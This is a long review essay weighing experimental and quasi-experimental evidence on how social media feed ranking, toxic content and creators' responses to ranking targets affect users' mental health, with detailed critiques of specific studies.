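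A classifier gave each text a score from 0 to 1, predicting the share of people who would call it toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable). The extension hid everything above 0.3. Over six weeks this removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies in the treated group's browsers and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

Treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9.2%) on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. Treated users' time on 38 other websites rose by 1.8 minutes a day, so they did not simply go offline. The posts and comments they wrote also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

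Toxic posts evidently hold people's attention, as the economists' models of harmful yet engaging content assume. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. A toxicity filter removes both hateful posts and posts with profanity, but evidence on whether such posts harm readers was mixed. Participants seemed to want more money to read posts like a hateful one than posts like a neutral one, which suggests that the hateful post made them worse off. But swearing made no significant difference to the amount they wanted, and people found a post with profanity more entertaining than a milder version.

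### Toxic posts and symptoms of anxiety and depression

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to test whether removing toxic posts helps the people who would have read them. They enrolled 1,394 US residents in two waves, one during the 2024 presidential campaign and one between May and September 2025. Recruitment advertisements offered a paid chance to improve one's social media experience and didn't mention toxicity.

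The extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit, and assigned each person at random to one of four groups.

| Group | People enrolled | What the extension hid | Share of content hidden | Toxic share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 257 | Nothing | 0% | 7.6% |
| Random hiding | 283 | Posts and comments at random | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Toxicity hiding | 390 | Toxicity score above 0.33 | 7.6% | 0.07% |
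| Toxicity and alienation hiding | 464 | The same, plus alienation score above 0.7 | 9.0% | 0.03% |

The alienation score measures language that treats an opposing person or group as inferior or less than human. It made little difference to what the extension hid or to the results. As planned, the main analysis combines the two groups that had toxic content hidden and compares them with the two control groups.

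Participants completed the GAD-7 and PHQ-8 before the filter began hiding posts and again six weeks later, so their second answers covered a period when the filter was running. The analysis includes the 664 people who completed the second survey and used at least one of the platforms with the extension on.

Hiding toxic content raised a combined index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 SD relative to the control groups, or about 0.7 points on the GAD-7 and 0.9 on the PHQ-8. This worsening was about a third the size of the improvement that another experiment found after four weeks with a meditation app.

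The share of people scoring 10 or more on either scale rose by 9.3 percentage points, from about 30%. The paper's headline figure is 12.1 points, but it uses a rescaled depression score that in effect lowers the PHQ-8 cutoff to 9. Even 9.3 points looks high, because a shift of 0.15 SD would push only about 5% of people over the cutoff if scores were normally distributed. The two results are compatible, since real symptom scores are skewed and the 95% range for the increase runs from about 3 to 16 points, but the average scores are a safer guide to the size of the effect.

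### What random hiding rules out

An extension that removes posts could upset people for reasons unrelated to toxicity. The feed might run out sooner, conversations might become hard to follow, or the page might seem broken. On Facebook, the extension replaced hidden comments with the words "Deleted comment", which some people may have found irritating.

To test for this, random hiding removes a similar amount of content regardless of toxicity. The table shows the relevant comparisons. Positive numbers mean worse symptoms, and the ranges come from the published standard errors and P values.

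| Comparison | Change in symptoms, in SDs (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Toxicity hiding against both control groups | +0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) |
| Toxicity hiding against random hiding | +0.20 (0.07 to 0.33) |
| Random hiding against no hiding | −0.08 (−0.24 to 0.08) |

Random hiding had no detectable effect on symptoms, and the point estimate was a decrease. The data are still compatible with disruption raising symptoms by up to about 0.08 SD, but that is only about half of the main result. Random hiding removed slightly less content than toxicity hiding (6.0% against an average of 8.3%), but hiding the extra 2.3 percentage points would have to be extraordinarily upsetting to explain the difference in symptoms.

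Participants' expectations are also unlikely to explain the results. Treated participants were no more likely than those in the control groups to report that their social media experience had changed, so few of them can have worked out what the extension did.

Someone deciding whether to moderate needs a different comparison, because the usual alternative to hiding toxic posts is hiding nothing. The last two rows of the table imply that hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by about 0.12 SD relative to hiding nothing. This estimate is smaller than the headline result and less certain, since only 257 people enrolled in the group with no hiding.

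### How well the result holds up

The team analysed fewer than half of the people it enrolled. About 50% completed the six-week survey in both the treated and control groups, so the filter doesn't seem to have driven people out of the study. But different kinds of people may still have left each group. If those who felt better with a cleaner feed lost interest in the surveys, the filter would look worse than it was. For the average effect across everyone enrolled to be zero, the missing people would need to have improved by about 0.14 SD, which is possible, but there is no evidence for it in the data.

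The sample was also smaller than the planned size of about 2,578 participants, because recruitment through advertisements cost more than Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues expected. With a standard error of 0.05 SD, only results of at least 0.10 SD are statistically significant, so significant results from a study of this size tend to overstate the true effect. The registered analysis, which includes everyone who completed the second survey whether or not they used the extension, gives 0.14 SD (0.05 to 0.23). Applying the registered method only to the 664 people in the main analysis gives 0.12 SD.

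The comparison between the two waves is more reassuring. After seeing that symptoms had unexpectedly worsened in the first wave, the team repeated the experiment outside an election campaign. The effect did not differ detectably between the waves. Six weeks after the main survey, the effect was still about 0.13 SD, though fewer people responded.

The extension worked only on desktop computers. Participants said that they did 61% of their Facebook and X use and 67% of their Reddit use there, so they still saw toxic posts on their phones. If the effect grows in proportion to the amount filtered, a complete filter would do more harm than this one. But heavy desktop users are an unusual group, and a complete filter might have a different effect from a partial one. Stray and colleagues, who demoted toxic posts on the same three platforms instead of hiding them, found no detectable change in wellbeing.

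#### Loneliness as an explanation

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that toxic posts carry social information. A reader who sees an ugly argument among friends at least learns what those friends care about, and may feel cut off if it is hidden. In support, they report that loneliness rose by 0.34 SD in the treated group, their largest effect on any outcome.

This estimate comes from only 171 people. The team added the loneliness questions after seeing the first wave's six-week results, so only the second wave answered them both before and after six weeks of filtering. The survey also accidentally left out one of the scale's three questions, the one about feeling isolated from others. First-wave participants answered the remaining two at twelve weeks, when the treated group was only 0.07 SD lonelier (−0.16 to 0.30). Combining the waves gives 0.21 SD, which is still statistically significant.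 But depression and loneliness can each cause the other, and the surveys measured both at the same time.

Some differences between users fit the explanation. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary accounts, which the team treats as a sign of personal ties. The estimated effect was 0.17 SD for Facebook and 0.21 SD for X but only 0.01 SD for Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know one another. These comparisons are not randomised, and people who prefer Reddit differ from people who prefer Facebook in many ways.

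The team also suggests that people missed hostile posts from their own political side. Toxic political posts that suited the user's party outnumbered those that suited the other party by at least three to one on Facebook and Reddit, and by somewhat less on X. But only about 9% of toxic posts on Facebook were political, so this can explain little of what happened there.

#### Readers, targets and everyone else

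The experiment measured how filtering affects the people whose feeds are filtered. It didn't measure the effect on people whom toxic posts attack, who might benefit a great deal if the posts disappeared. It also didn't measure any benefit to other users when people with filtered feeds write less toxic posts, as they did in the 2022 experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say their result is no reason to abandon moderation. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, but they haven't tested this.

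A platform-wide filter could also affect readers differently from the one in the experiment, which hid arguments that participants' friends could still see and discuss. If a platform removed the same posts for everyone, nobody would be left out of the conversation, and any loneliness from missing it should shrink. Fear of missing out barely changed among the treated users, which counts slightly against this possibility, but that evidence comes from the same 171 people.

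### Which explanation the result counts against

The 2026 experiment is good evidence against one supply explanation of social media's harms, that rude and hostile posts make their readers anxious or depressed. Removing nearly all such posts from people's desktop feeds did not reduce symptoms, and the 95% range excludes even a small average improvement. The result also weakens the case for treating toxic posts as the economists' harmful yet engaging content, at least where the harm is to the reader's mental health.

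The experiment doesn't show that the ranking is to blame instead. If only the target mattered, filtering the posts would make little difference, but here it made people worse off, so the result fits neither simple explanation. The bigger problem is that all four groups had the platform's own ranking, so the experiment can't measure the ranking's effect. For example, hiding toxic posts could raise symptoms by 0.15 SD whether engagement ranking lowers wellbeing by 0.10 SD compared with a chronological feed or has no effect.

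The study also did not test other ways that content supply could affect wellbeing, because its classifier only detected rudeness in text. It would pass a polite post about extreme dieting, a distressing report from a war or an acquaintance's enviable holiday, and it might miss a video with a harmless caption. The low threshold also caught both hatred and casual swearing, so the filter's overall effect could combine a benefit from removing hatred with a harm from removing casual swearing.

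The result also depends on what replaced the toxic posts, because the experiment measured their effect relative to their replacements. If the replacements were mostly pictures of other people's successes, symptoms might rise because those pictures did more harm than the toxic posts had. The random-hiding group can't settle this because its replacements were the usual mixture, including toxic posts. Researchers could test it by replacing one group's toxic posts with neutral posts that the researchers select.

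### When the ranking responds to the change in posts

All of this assumes that changing the posts doesn't change the ranking. A company may keep the same optimisation target, but its system keeps learning each user's tastes from their behaviour. If an extension hides toxic posts from a user, they can no longer click on them. The system may treat the missing clicks as a loss of interest and select fewer toxic posts, or fewer posts on the same subjects.

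The extension experiments could check for this because they recorded what the platform sent before hiding anything. One of the researchers explains in a ProMarket article that in 2022 the platforms kept sending treated users as much toxic content as they sent the control group. In the 2026 paper, toxic posts and comments made up 8.6% of what the platforms sent treated users and 7.8% of what they sent the control groups, and the difference was not significant once the team adjusted for when people joined. So the rankings apparently did not change how much toxic content they delivered within six weeks, though they could still have changed in ways that a toxicity score doesn't measure.

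A campaign on a Chinese short-video app suggests that a ranking can respond strongly to a very small change. In 2022 the owner of the app, which has more than 400 million daily users, recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the effects. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped once one reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so it added at most one video per person, compared with the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives each day.

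Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, as did 2% of the control group. The campaign was supposed to reduce late-night use, but the treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the treatment ended, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

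Their feeds had also changed. During those eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games was about 4% higher than in the control group (roughly 4.1% of the feed instead of 3.9%). The shares for anime and sport also rose, while those for books, cars and news fell. By then both groups had the same scoring formula and the same pool of videos, so the difference must have come from what the users did or from what the system had learned about them.

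Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. When these users responded to the reminders, the system recommended more entertainment of related kinds. In support, they show that the categories that gained most in the feed had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, but that increase did not follow the same pattern. It might have done so if the celebrities had simply advertised their own kind of entertainment.

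This is an inference, because the researchers could not see the system's estimates of anyone's tastes. It fits badly with the small rise in celebrity videos, which gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games, although the system had supposedly detected a taste for celebrities. Time of day could also be involved, because the system takes the hour into account when it scores videos. People who stay up later may therefore get more games even if the system's estimates of their tastes have not changed.

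The effect is also surprisingly large. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, then receiving one nearly doubled night-time use among the people who saw it because of the boost. Random assignment still makes it hard to attribute the lasting difference to anything but the campaign, however the campaign produced it.

An effect on wellbeing measured weeks after a change in content may include the ranking's response to that change. Suppose a platform removes gossip videos and users' wellbeing rises by 0.05 SD. The system then learns to hold their attention with games, and the lost sleep lowers their wellbeing by 0.03 SD. A survey after two months would find a benefit of 0.02 SD. That is the right figure for a regulator judging whether a ban on gossip helps, but it understates the harm that gossip was doing.

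A platform could separate the two parts by changing the content for a group of users and freezing the system's estimates of their tastes for a random half of them. Outside researchers can't do that, but they can record the feed before filtering it, and keep recording after they turn the filter off to see whether the mix of posts has shifted.

Even a platform would have trouble keeping its control group unaffected by the treatment, because recommender systems learn from all users, and treated users' responses can alter what the control group sees. Luo and colleagues think this made their estimates too small, though probably not by much, since only 10% of users were treated. They did not measure wellbeing, so it is unknown whether the people who stayed up later felt worse.

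## Using deactivations and past feed changes as evidence

Much of the public argument about social media and mental health rests on studies that did not vary ranking and posts separately. Some researchers took people off a platform, and others compared people before and after a platform or a new kind of feed arrived. These studies often have large samples and, unlike most of the feed experiments, measure mood or symptoms directly, but it is harder to tell what caused their results.

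### Taking people off a platform

In autumn 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 US Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). They then paid a random group of the 61% who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a larger version before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). About a quarter of them deactivated for six weeks and the rest for only the first week, so the groups differed by five weeks of access.

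Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied people gaining access to Facebook instead. It opened to US colleges one after another between February 2004 and September 2006. The researchers combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with a national survey of student health to estimate how mental health changed once a college's students could join.

| Change in access | Outcome | Effect, in SDs (positive is better) |
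|---|---|---|
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | Index of happiness, life satisfaction and other wellbeing questions | +0.09 |
| Five more weeks off Facebook, 2020 | Happiness, depression and anxiety over four weeks | +0.060 |
| Five more weeks off Instagram, 2020 | The same | +0.041 |
| Facebook arrives at a college, 2004–2006 | Index of mental health | −0.085 |

The Instagram result is the least certain because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the study's many other outcomes. Still, all four results are in the same direction, and Makarin and Mandile (2025), in an article also called *Social Media and Mental Health*, conclude that causal research consistently finds social media harmful. That may be right about access as a whole, but it doesn't identify what about social media causes the harm.

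The ranking could do more harm than the deactivation result suggests, because deactivating also removes things that may have been good for people. Suppose engagement ranking lowers wellbeing by 0.10 SD compared with a chronological feed of the same posts, but having a chronological Facebook is 0.04 SD better than having none. Deactivation would then improve wellbeing by 0.06 SD, which is less than the 0.10 SD target effect. Deactivation would also improve wellbeing by 0.06 SD if the ranking had no effect and the posts or notifications did 0.06 SD of harm.

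The result also depends on what people do instead. In 2018, participants gained 60 minutes a day and reported spending most of it offline, watching television alone or seeing friends and family. The 2020 team measured app use on participants' phones and found that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The findings may differ because people had less to do offline during the pandemic, but self-reports of screen time are also unreliable. If those other apps also ranked their feeds by engagement, the 2020 experiment compared one such feed with another, and any harm common to both would not show up in the result.

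Timing may have made the 2020 estimates slightly too small. Accounts came back on November 4, but the final survey ran until November 18 and asked about the past four weeks. Someone who answered on the last day could have been back on the platform for two of those four weeks.

Both deactivation experiments also left out people who would have needed a lot of money to quit. In 2018, the median price for four weeks without Facebook was $100 after weighting the sample to resemble US users. The people left out may be those who benefit most from the platform or find it hardest to stop. The participants' friends stayed on Facebook, so anyone who left risked missing invitations and news. The college study avoids this last problem because whole communities gained access together.

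### Harm without a ranked feed

Facebook had no news feed during the rollout examined in the college study, as Allcott and colleagues point out. Students visited one another's pages instead. An engagement-ranked feed therefore can't have caused the 0.085 SD decline, though the study is sometimes cited as evidence against social media algorithms.

The study does offer evidence about another cause. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the decline to unfavourable social comparison, in which people measure their own lives against what others display. The effects were larger among students who might feel left out, such as those living off campus, from poorer families, or outside fraternities and sororities. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time. So a supply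 of other people's photographs and updates can plausibly harm students even without a ranking that selects the most enviable ones, though a ranking might make the comparisons worse.

### Daily limits that few people kept

A daily limit leaves the ranking and the posts unchanged and is meant to change only the time people spend. If a feed harms people mainly by keeping them scrolling, a limit should undo much of that harm.

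The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes four experiments by Andrea Howard and her students, forthcoming in Clinical Psychological Science. The first three recruited 644 iPhone users under 30 and asked a randomly chosen group to limit social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Their wellbeing did not improve relative to people who carried on as usual. But participants had been averaging nearly three hours a day, and of the 346 in the limited groups who sent follow-up data, only 10% stayed under the limit in at least one week.

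The fourth experiment relaxed the limit to 60 minutes and sent 229 young adults daily reminders. More than half of those asked to cut down missed the target on all 21 days, and two people met it every day. Neither use nor wellbeing differed significantly between the limited group and the control group.

These results show that asking ordinary young adults to cut down does little, but they don't show what cutting down would do, because hardly anyone did it. In another experiment, participants who were already distressed did cut down. PsyPost's *limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* reports that they halved their use, by 78 minutes a day, and became less lonely than the control group. The analysis covers only the 219 people who finished the study, and participants knew they were supposed to cut down, which could have affected their answers.

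Even if everyone obeyed a time limit, it would not completely isolate the effect of time spent. A ranked feed puts the highest-scoring posts first, so someone who reads for 30 minutes instead of three hours sees fewer posts, but a larger share of them score highly on the optimisation target.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

None of these studies changes the ranking, but platforms have changed it many times, and surveys running at the time can show what followed. A suitable comparison is hard to find, however. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their 2020 data, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

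A common solution is difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change rather than how they score at one point in time. In an invented example, Instagram introduces a ranked feed between two surveys that measure wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram users | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| Users of other platforms | 75 | 74 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −4 − (−1) = −3 points. Subtracting each group's starting score removes fixed differences between the groups, such as family background. Subtracting the other group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

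The estimate is correct only if Instagram users would also have lost 1 point without the new feed, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the two groups changed at the same rate in earlier years. For example, if Instagram users dropped from 74 to 72 the year before the new feed, while the others dropped from 76 to 75, the gap was already widening by 1 point a year. If that trend would have continued anyway, the new feed accounts for a drop of 2 points instead of 3.

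Difference-in-differences is less reliable when the groups start out far apart. Suppose 20% of Instagram users and 10% of non-users have symptoms of depression, and something unrelated to feeds increases both rates by half, to 30% and 15%. Difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute 5 percentage points of the users' increase to Instagram. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a blog post about the college study, makes the general point that there is less reason to expect two groups to change alike if they already look different. This matters for Facebook's rollout because more selective colleges generally got access first. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed for different linear trends at colleges that joined at different times, and also compared students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time.

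### Instagram's ranked feed in 2016

*The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to study a real change of target, Instagram's 2016 switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one. The data come from LISS, a long-running Dutch survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Mandile compared respondents who had an Instagram account with those who had accounts only on other platforms. After the change, the mental health of teenagers on Instagram worsened relative to the comparison group.

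Mandile checked whether falling stigma or teenagers being more likely to report problems could explain the result, and concluded that neither could. Further evidence in the paper suggests that the ranking favours negative social comparisons.

Instagram's 2016 ranking change has an advantage over the experiment on X as a test of the optimisation target. Instagram's main feed still consisted of posts from accounts the user followed, plus advertisements, so the new ranking mostly re-ordered posts that were already there. The change also moved users from a chronological feed to a ranked one, the direction that affected political views on X.

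#### Who had an Instagram account

The comparison depends on who chose Instagram. Following the same people over time removes fixed differences between them, but teenagers grow older between surveys. If Instagram attracted more girls, and girls' mental health tends to worsen more than boys' in the mid-teens, the Instagram group's mental health would have declined faster under any feed. Comparing girls with girls of the same age would address this, but LISS surveys the whole Dutch population, of which teenagers are a small part, so each comparison would include few people.

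Several years of parallel trends before 2016 would support the comparison, but another change that began that year could still explain a difference afterwards. The comparison group was also exposed to ranking, since Facebook had ranked its feed for years and Twitter made a ranked timeline its default in early 2016. If Twitter's change also harmed its users, the comparison would make Instagram's ranking look less harmful than it was.

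#### Stories arrived the same summer

Instagram released Stories, posts that disappear after a day, in August 2016, about two months after it began rolling out the ranked feed widely. A yearly survey would capture the combined effects of both changes. Stories altered the interface and encouraged people to post more of their daily lives, which might well increase social comparison too. We therefore can't determine which change was responsible from evidence that teenagers were comparing themselves with others, especially since Facebook apparently led college students to make such comparisons even without a feed.

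Researchers could try to separate them by comparing people who followed few accounts with people who followed many. Someone who followed 20 accounts could read every new post in either order, so the ranking would make little difference to what they saw, but someone who followed 800 would miss most posts, and the ranking would determine which ones. Stories reached both groups, so if mental health worsened mainly among people who followed many accounts, that would suggest the ranking was the cause, provided the two groups' mental health was not already on different trends. Instagram could do this with its own records, and outside researchers could if participants donated their data.

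#### Which paths the estimate includes

Because all of Instagram changed, the estimate can include all four paths from target to wellbeing, even creators' adaptation, as well as effects that reach users through their friends. If the new ranking had been the only change specific to Instagram users, Mandile would have measured something close to its total effect. Some of that effect could still have reached the comparison group, because people who adapted their photographs to Instagram's ranking may have posted the same ones on Facebook. This would make the two groups look more alike. The later surveys would also capture more of the slower paths than the first survey after the change.

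This breadth may be one reason why Mandile found harm and Gauthier and colleagues, who randomised individuals on X for seven weeks, did not. But the two studies also measured different outcomes in different groups. Mandile studied Dutch teenagers on a photo-sharing app, while Gauthier and colleagues studied mostly adults on a platform full of political argument. Mandile's result is the most direct evidence so far that a platform-wide change of target harmed users' mental health, but I would not put much weight on it alone while Stories explains the timing equally well.

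### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia may soon provide a new case. Its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). Under the government's plan, set out in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose either personalised recommendations or the accounts they follow as their default feed. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger teenagers from social media.

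Nobody can measure the effects of Australia's plan yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that there is a 12-month transition and that the government is still consulting on the detailed rules. The plan also doesn't specify how platforms must order posts in the followed-accounts feed, so that feed may not be chronological.

If a platform ranks posts from followed accounts by engagement, people who switch to that feed get a different supply under much the same target. X did not offer this middle feed to Gauthier and colleagues. If the platform also offers a chronological version, researchers could randomly assign each volunteer to one of the three feeds and estimate the supply and target effects separately.

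People choose whether to switch, so comparing those who do with those who don't would be misleading. A difference-in-differences comparison of Australia and New Zealand before and after the change would avoid that problem. But the same law requires platforms to reduce other risks, including harmful design features for under-18s, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the law's requirements.

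Sending the notifications in random order would be better. Suppose half of users get theirs three months before the rest, and 20% of that half switch. If switching improves wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the average for everyone notified early rises by only 0.01 SD. Dividing 0.01 by 0.20 gives the effect on those who switched, as long as the notification affects wellbeing only by getting people to switch. But researchers would need survey answers from about 157,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

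Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred platforms to leave recommendations off unless users ask for them. This would also make research easier, because many people never change a default. If 80% ended up with the followed-accounts feed and the effect on them was the same, the average difference would be 0.04 SD, and about 9,800 people in each half would be enough to detect it.

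Either version would mostly test the effect of switching recommendations off for people who have used them for years. As on X, a small effect would therefore not show that the ranking had been harmless. Researchers would also need to record how long people spend on each app, including the ones they move to.

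## Measuring how creators adapt to the target

Sending Australia's notifications in random order would not show how creators respond, because users in both halves of the experiment would read posts by the same people. Creators may change what they post once they learn what the ranking rewards, and an experiment on users can miss most of a target's effect because it doesn't capture this supply response.

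Suppose a user reads 100 posts a day, and each hostile post lowers their wellbeing by 0.005 SD. Engagement ranking shows hostile posts 1.2 times as often as a chronological feed with the same supply. Hostile posts make up 5% of what creators write when they are used to a chronological feed, and 20% after a few years of engagement ranking.

| Comparison | Hostile posts in the engagement feed | Hostile posts in the chronological feed | Difference in wellbeing |
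|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on users when the ranking launches | 6 | 5 | −0.005 SD |
| Experiment on users after creators adapt | 24 | 20 | −0.02 SD |
| Whole platform, each feed with the posts people write for it | 24 | 5 | −0.095 SD |

Even the later experiment measures only about a fifth of the total effect, because the other 15 hostile posts appear in both groups' feeds and cancel out in the comparison. A larger sample would make the estimate of −0.02 more precise but would not capture the rest of the effect.

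If creators instead respond to an engagement target by making better posts, an experiment on users will make the target look worse than it is. Measuring the direction and size of the response therefore requires data on what creators post.

### News outlets after Instagram promoted video

In 2022 Instagram began to favour video over pictures to attract TikTok's users. Its head, Adam Mosseri, announced the first test on May 3. On June 30 the company said it would turn all videos under 15 minutes into Reels, its short-video format. Many users objected, and on July 28 Mosseri promised to reconsider. *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) follows 20 French newspapers and magazines through these changes, using 23,283 posts from February 2022 to April 2023.

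On consumption, the study reports that likes and comments on video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, but the regression uses logarithms, so its coefficient of 0.45 means a rise of about 57%. Pictures are an awkward comparison group because a ranking that promotes video has to demote something else. In the same regression, engagement with picture posts fell by about 15%, while engagement with video posts rose by about 34%. The data don't include views for pictures, so the study can't show whether people liked videos more or just saw more of them.

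Production changed less and more slowly. The share of posts with video rose by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 22%. Most of the increase happened from September onwards, four months after the first announcement and after Mosseri had promised to reconsider. By the end of the period, outlets were publishing nearly twice as many video posts as before and just as many picture posts. Eight outlets, including *Le Monde* and *Elle*, increased their share of video posts from 18% to 34%, while the other 12 hardly changed.

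This production estimate has no control group, since every outlet faced the same new ranking. Publishers may have been moving towards video anyway because of TikTok. The months before the change also included a French presidential election and the invasion of Ukraine, which could have affected how outlets covered the news. Comparing the same outlets' posts on a platform that kept its ranking would have been more convincing. Bauer and Soulié attribute the delay to the cost of making videos and the time it took outlets to learn that videos were worth making. This explanation is plausible, but a long delay also leaves more time for something else to cause the change.

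If four months is typical, the seven-week experiment on X would have been too short to detect a supply response even if it had changed everyone's feed. Bauer and Soulié also did not measure wellbeing, and a move from pictures to video is little evidence of harm, since a video of a cabinet meeting is presumably no more upsetting than a photograph of one.

### Re-ranking a fixed set of Reddit posts

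*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, by Moehring (2023), who also contributed to *Better Feeds*, measures how a post's position on Reddit affects the number of comments it receives, not what creators produce. The study covers the site's largest politics community, where members post and discuss links to news articles. Reddit had published its ranking formula, which combines a post's votes with its age, so Moehring could compare neighbouring posts whose order depended on small differences in score. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%.

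Moehring then modelled which articles each user would comment on and simulated different orderings of the same 25 posts. When the ranking maximised each user's predicted comments, the average share of comments going to high-credibility publishers stayed at 79.0%. But the share fell for 41.3% of users, mainly those who already commented more on less credible publishers. A ranking that also gave weight to credibility raised the average share by 6.8 percentage points and reduced comments by only 2%.

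These results are all about consumption. In the simulation, submitters and publishers don't change what they submit or write. The 43.6% figure shows how much a submitter can gain from a higher position, and Moehring cites experiments in which people who received comments on their posts then posted more. Together, these findings suggest that ranking could affect supply, since a higher position brings more comments, which lead people to post more. However, posting more doesn't mean posting different content, and the evidence for the two links comes from separate studies.

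If submitters learned that links to less credible publishers no longer reached the top, the credibility-weighted ranking might improve people's news by more than 6.8 points. A simulation with fixed posts can't include that additional gain.

### A model of creators competing for engagement

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let the posts change. In their model, two or more creators each make one post and choose how much to invest in quality and how many tricks to use, such as sensational headlines. In the version they base on Twitter:

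engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = baseline + quality − tricks / tolerance

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here γ, the cost of tricks relative to quality, is below 1, so tricks are always the cheaper way to raise engagement. The platform shows each user the most engaging post that wouldn't leave them worse off than not looking. The creator of that post earns 1, and the others earn nothing but still bear their costs.

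Consider an example with two creators and identical users, with a tolerance and baseline of 1, where tricks take no effort to add. If one creator's post leaves users with any benefit, the other can beat it by adding more tricks. Both therefore add tricks until users are only just willing to look. They also put effort into quality, because each unit of quality allows another unit of tricks. Users see fairly good posts, with an average quality of 0.67, but gain nothing from them. If the platform instead chose posts at random, neither creator would add quality or tricks, and users would receive the baseline benefit of 1.

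The table applies the model's equilibrium formulas to this case and to one where tricks cost half as much as quality. The middle row represents an experiment that moves one user to a random feed while creators keep writing for engagement.

| User's average benefit | Tricks are free (γ = 0) | Tricks cost half as much as quality (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking for everyone | 0 | 0.08 |
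| Random feed for one user | 0 | 0.25 |
| Random feed for everyone | 1 | 1 |

If tricks take creators no effort, the experiment would measure no effect from the ranking, even though the ranking removes the whole benefit of 1 for every user. If tricks take some effort, the experiment would measure an effect of −0.17, while the true total is −0.92. A single user who gets a random feed gains little because creators made every post in it to compete for engagement.

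Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are identical and the baseline benefit is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves users worse off than recommending at random. They also show that when users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators aim at narrow groups of users and each invests less when there is a smaller audience to win.

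In this model, the quality users see falls as tricks become harder, because creators have to put more of their effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming easier. But higher quality doesn't always mean that users benefit more. In the example, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the average quality users see from 0.67 to 0.14, yet their benefit rises slightly because some posts contain fewer tricks.

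The comparison with random recommendations depends heavily on the assumption that users are identical. With two types of user, engagement ranking can do better than random if their tolerances are fairly similar, and worse if they are far apart. The model also assumes that creators care only about reach, which fits a news outlet better than a friend posting photos. Like Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it assumes that users never misjudge whether looking will leave them worse off.

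The model has little empirical support. It predicts that posts with more tricks will also have higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on Milli and colleagues' Twitter data, using the author's anger to measure tricks and the number of favourites to measure quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But favourites are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets attract more engagement.

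### Ranking as a selection environment

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) makes a more general case for studying creators. It describes engagement ranking as a selection environment, where the ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. On this view, a ranking could seriously damage what people post even if experiments find little short-term effect on what readers believe.

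The article is a commentary that starts from two earlier experiments, the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram and Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. Their different results for political attitudes are good evidence that effects on readers vary. Neither experiment could detect a change in the supply of content. The article shows that a large change in supply is compatible with both experiments, but how large the change is remains an open question.

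Törnberg (2026) similarly argues in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?* that the large exposure studies measured the wrong thing, because media change politics mainly through the competition among people trying to be heard. The political scientist Kevin Munger suggests that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

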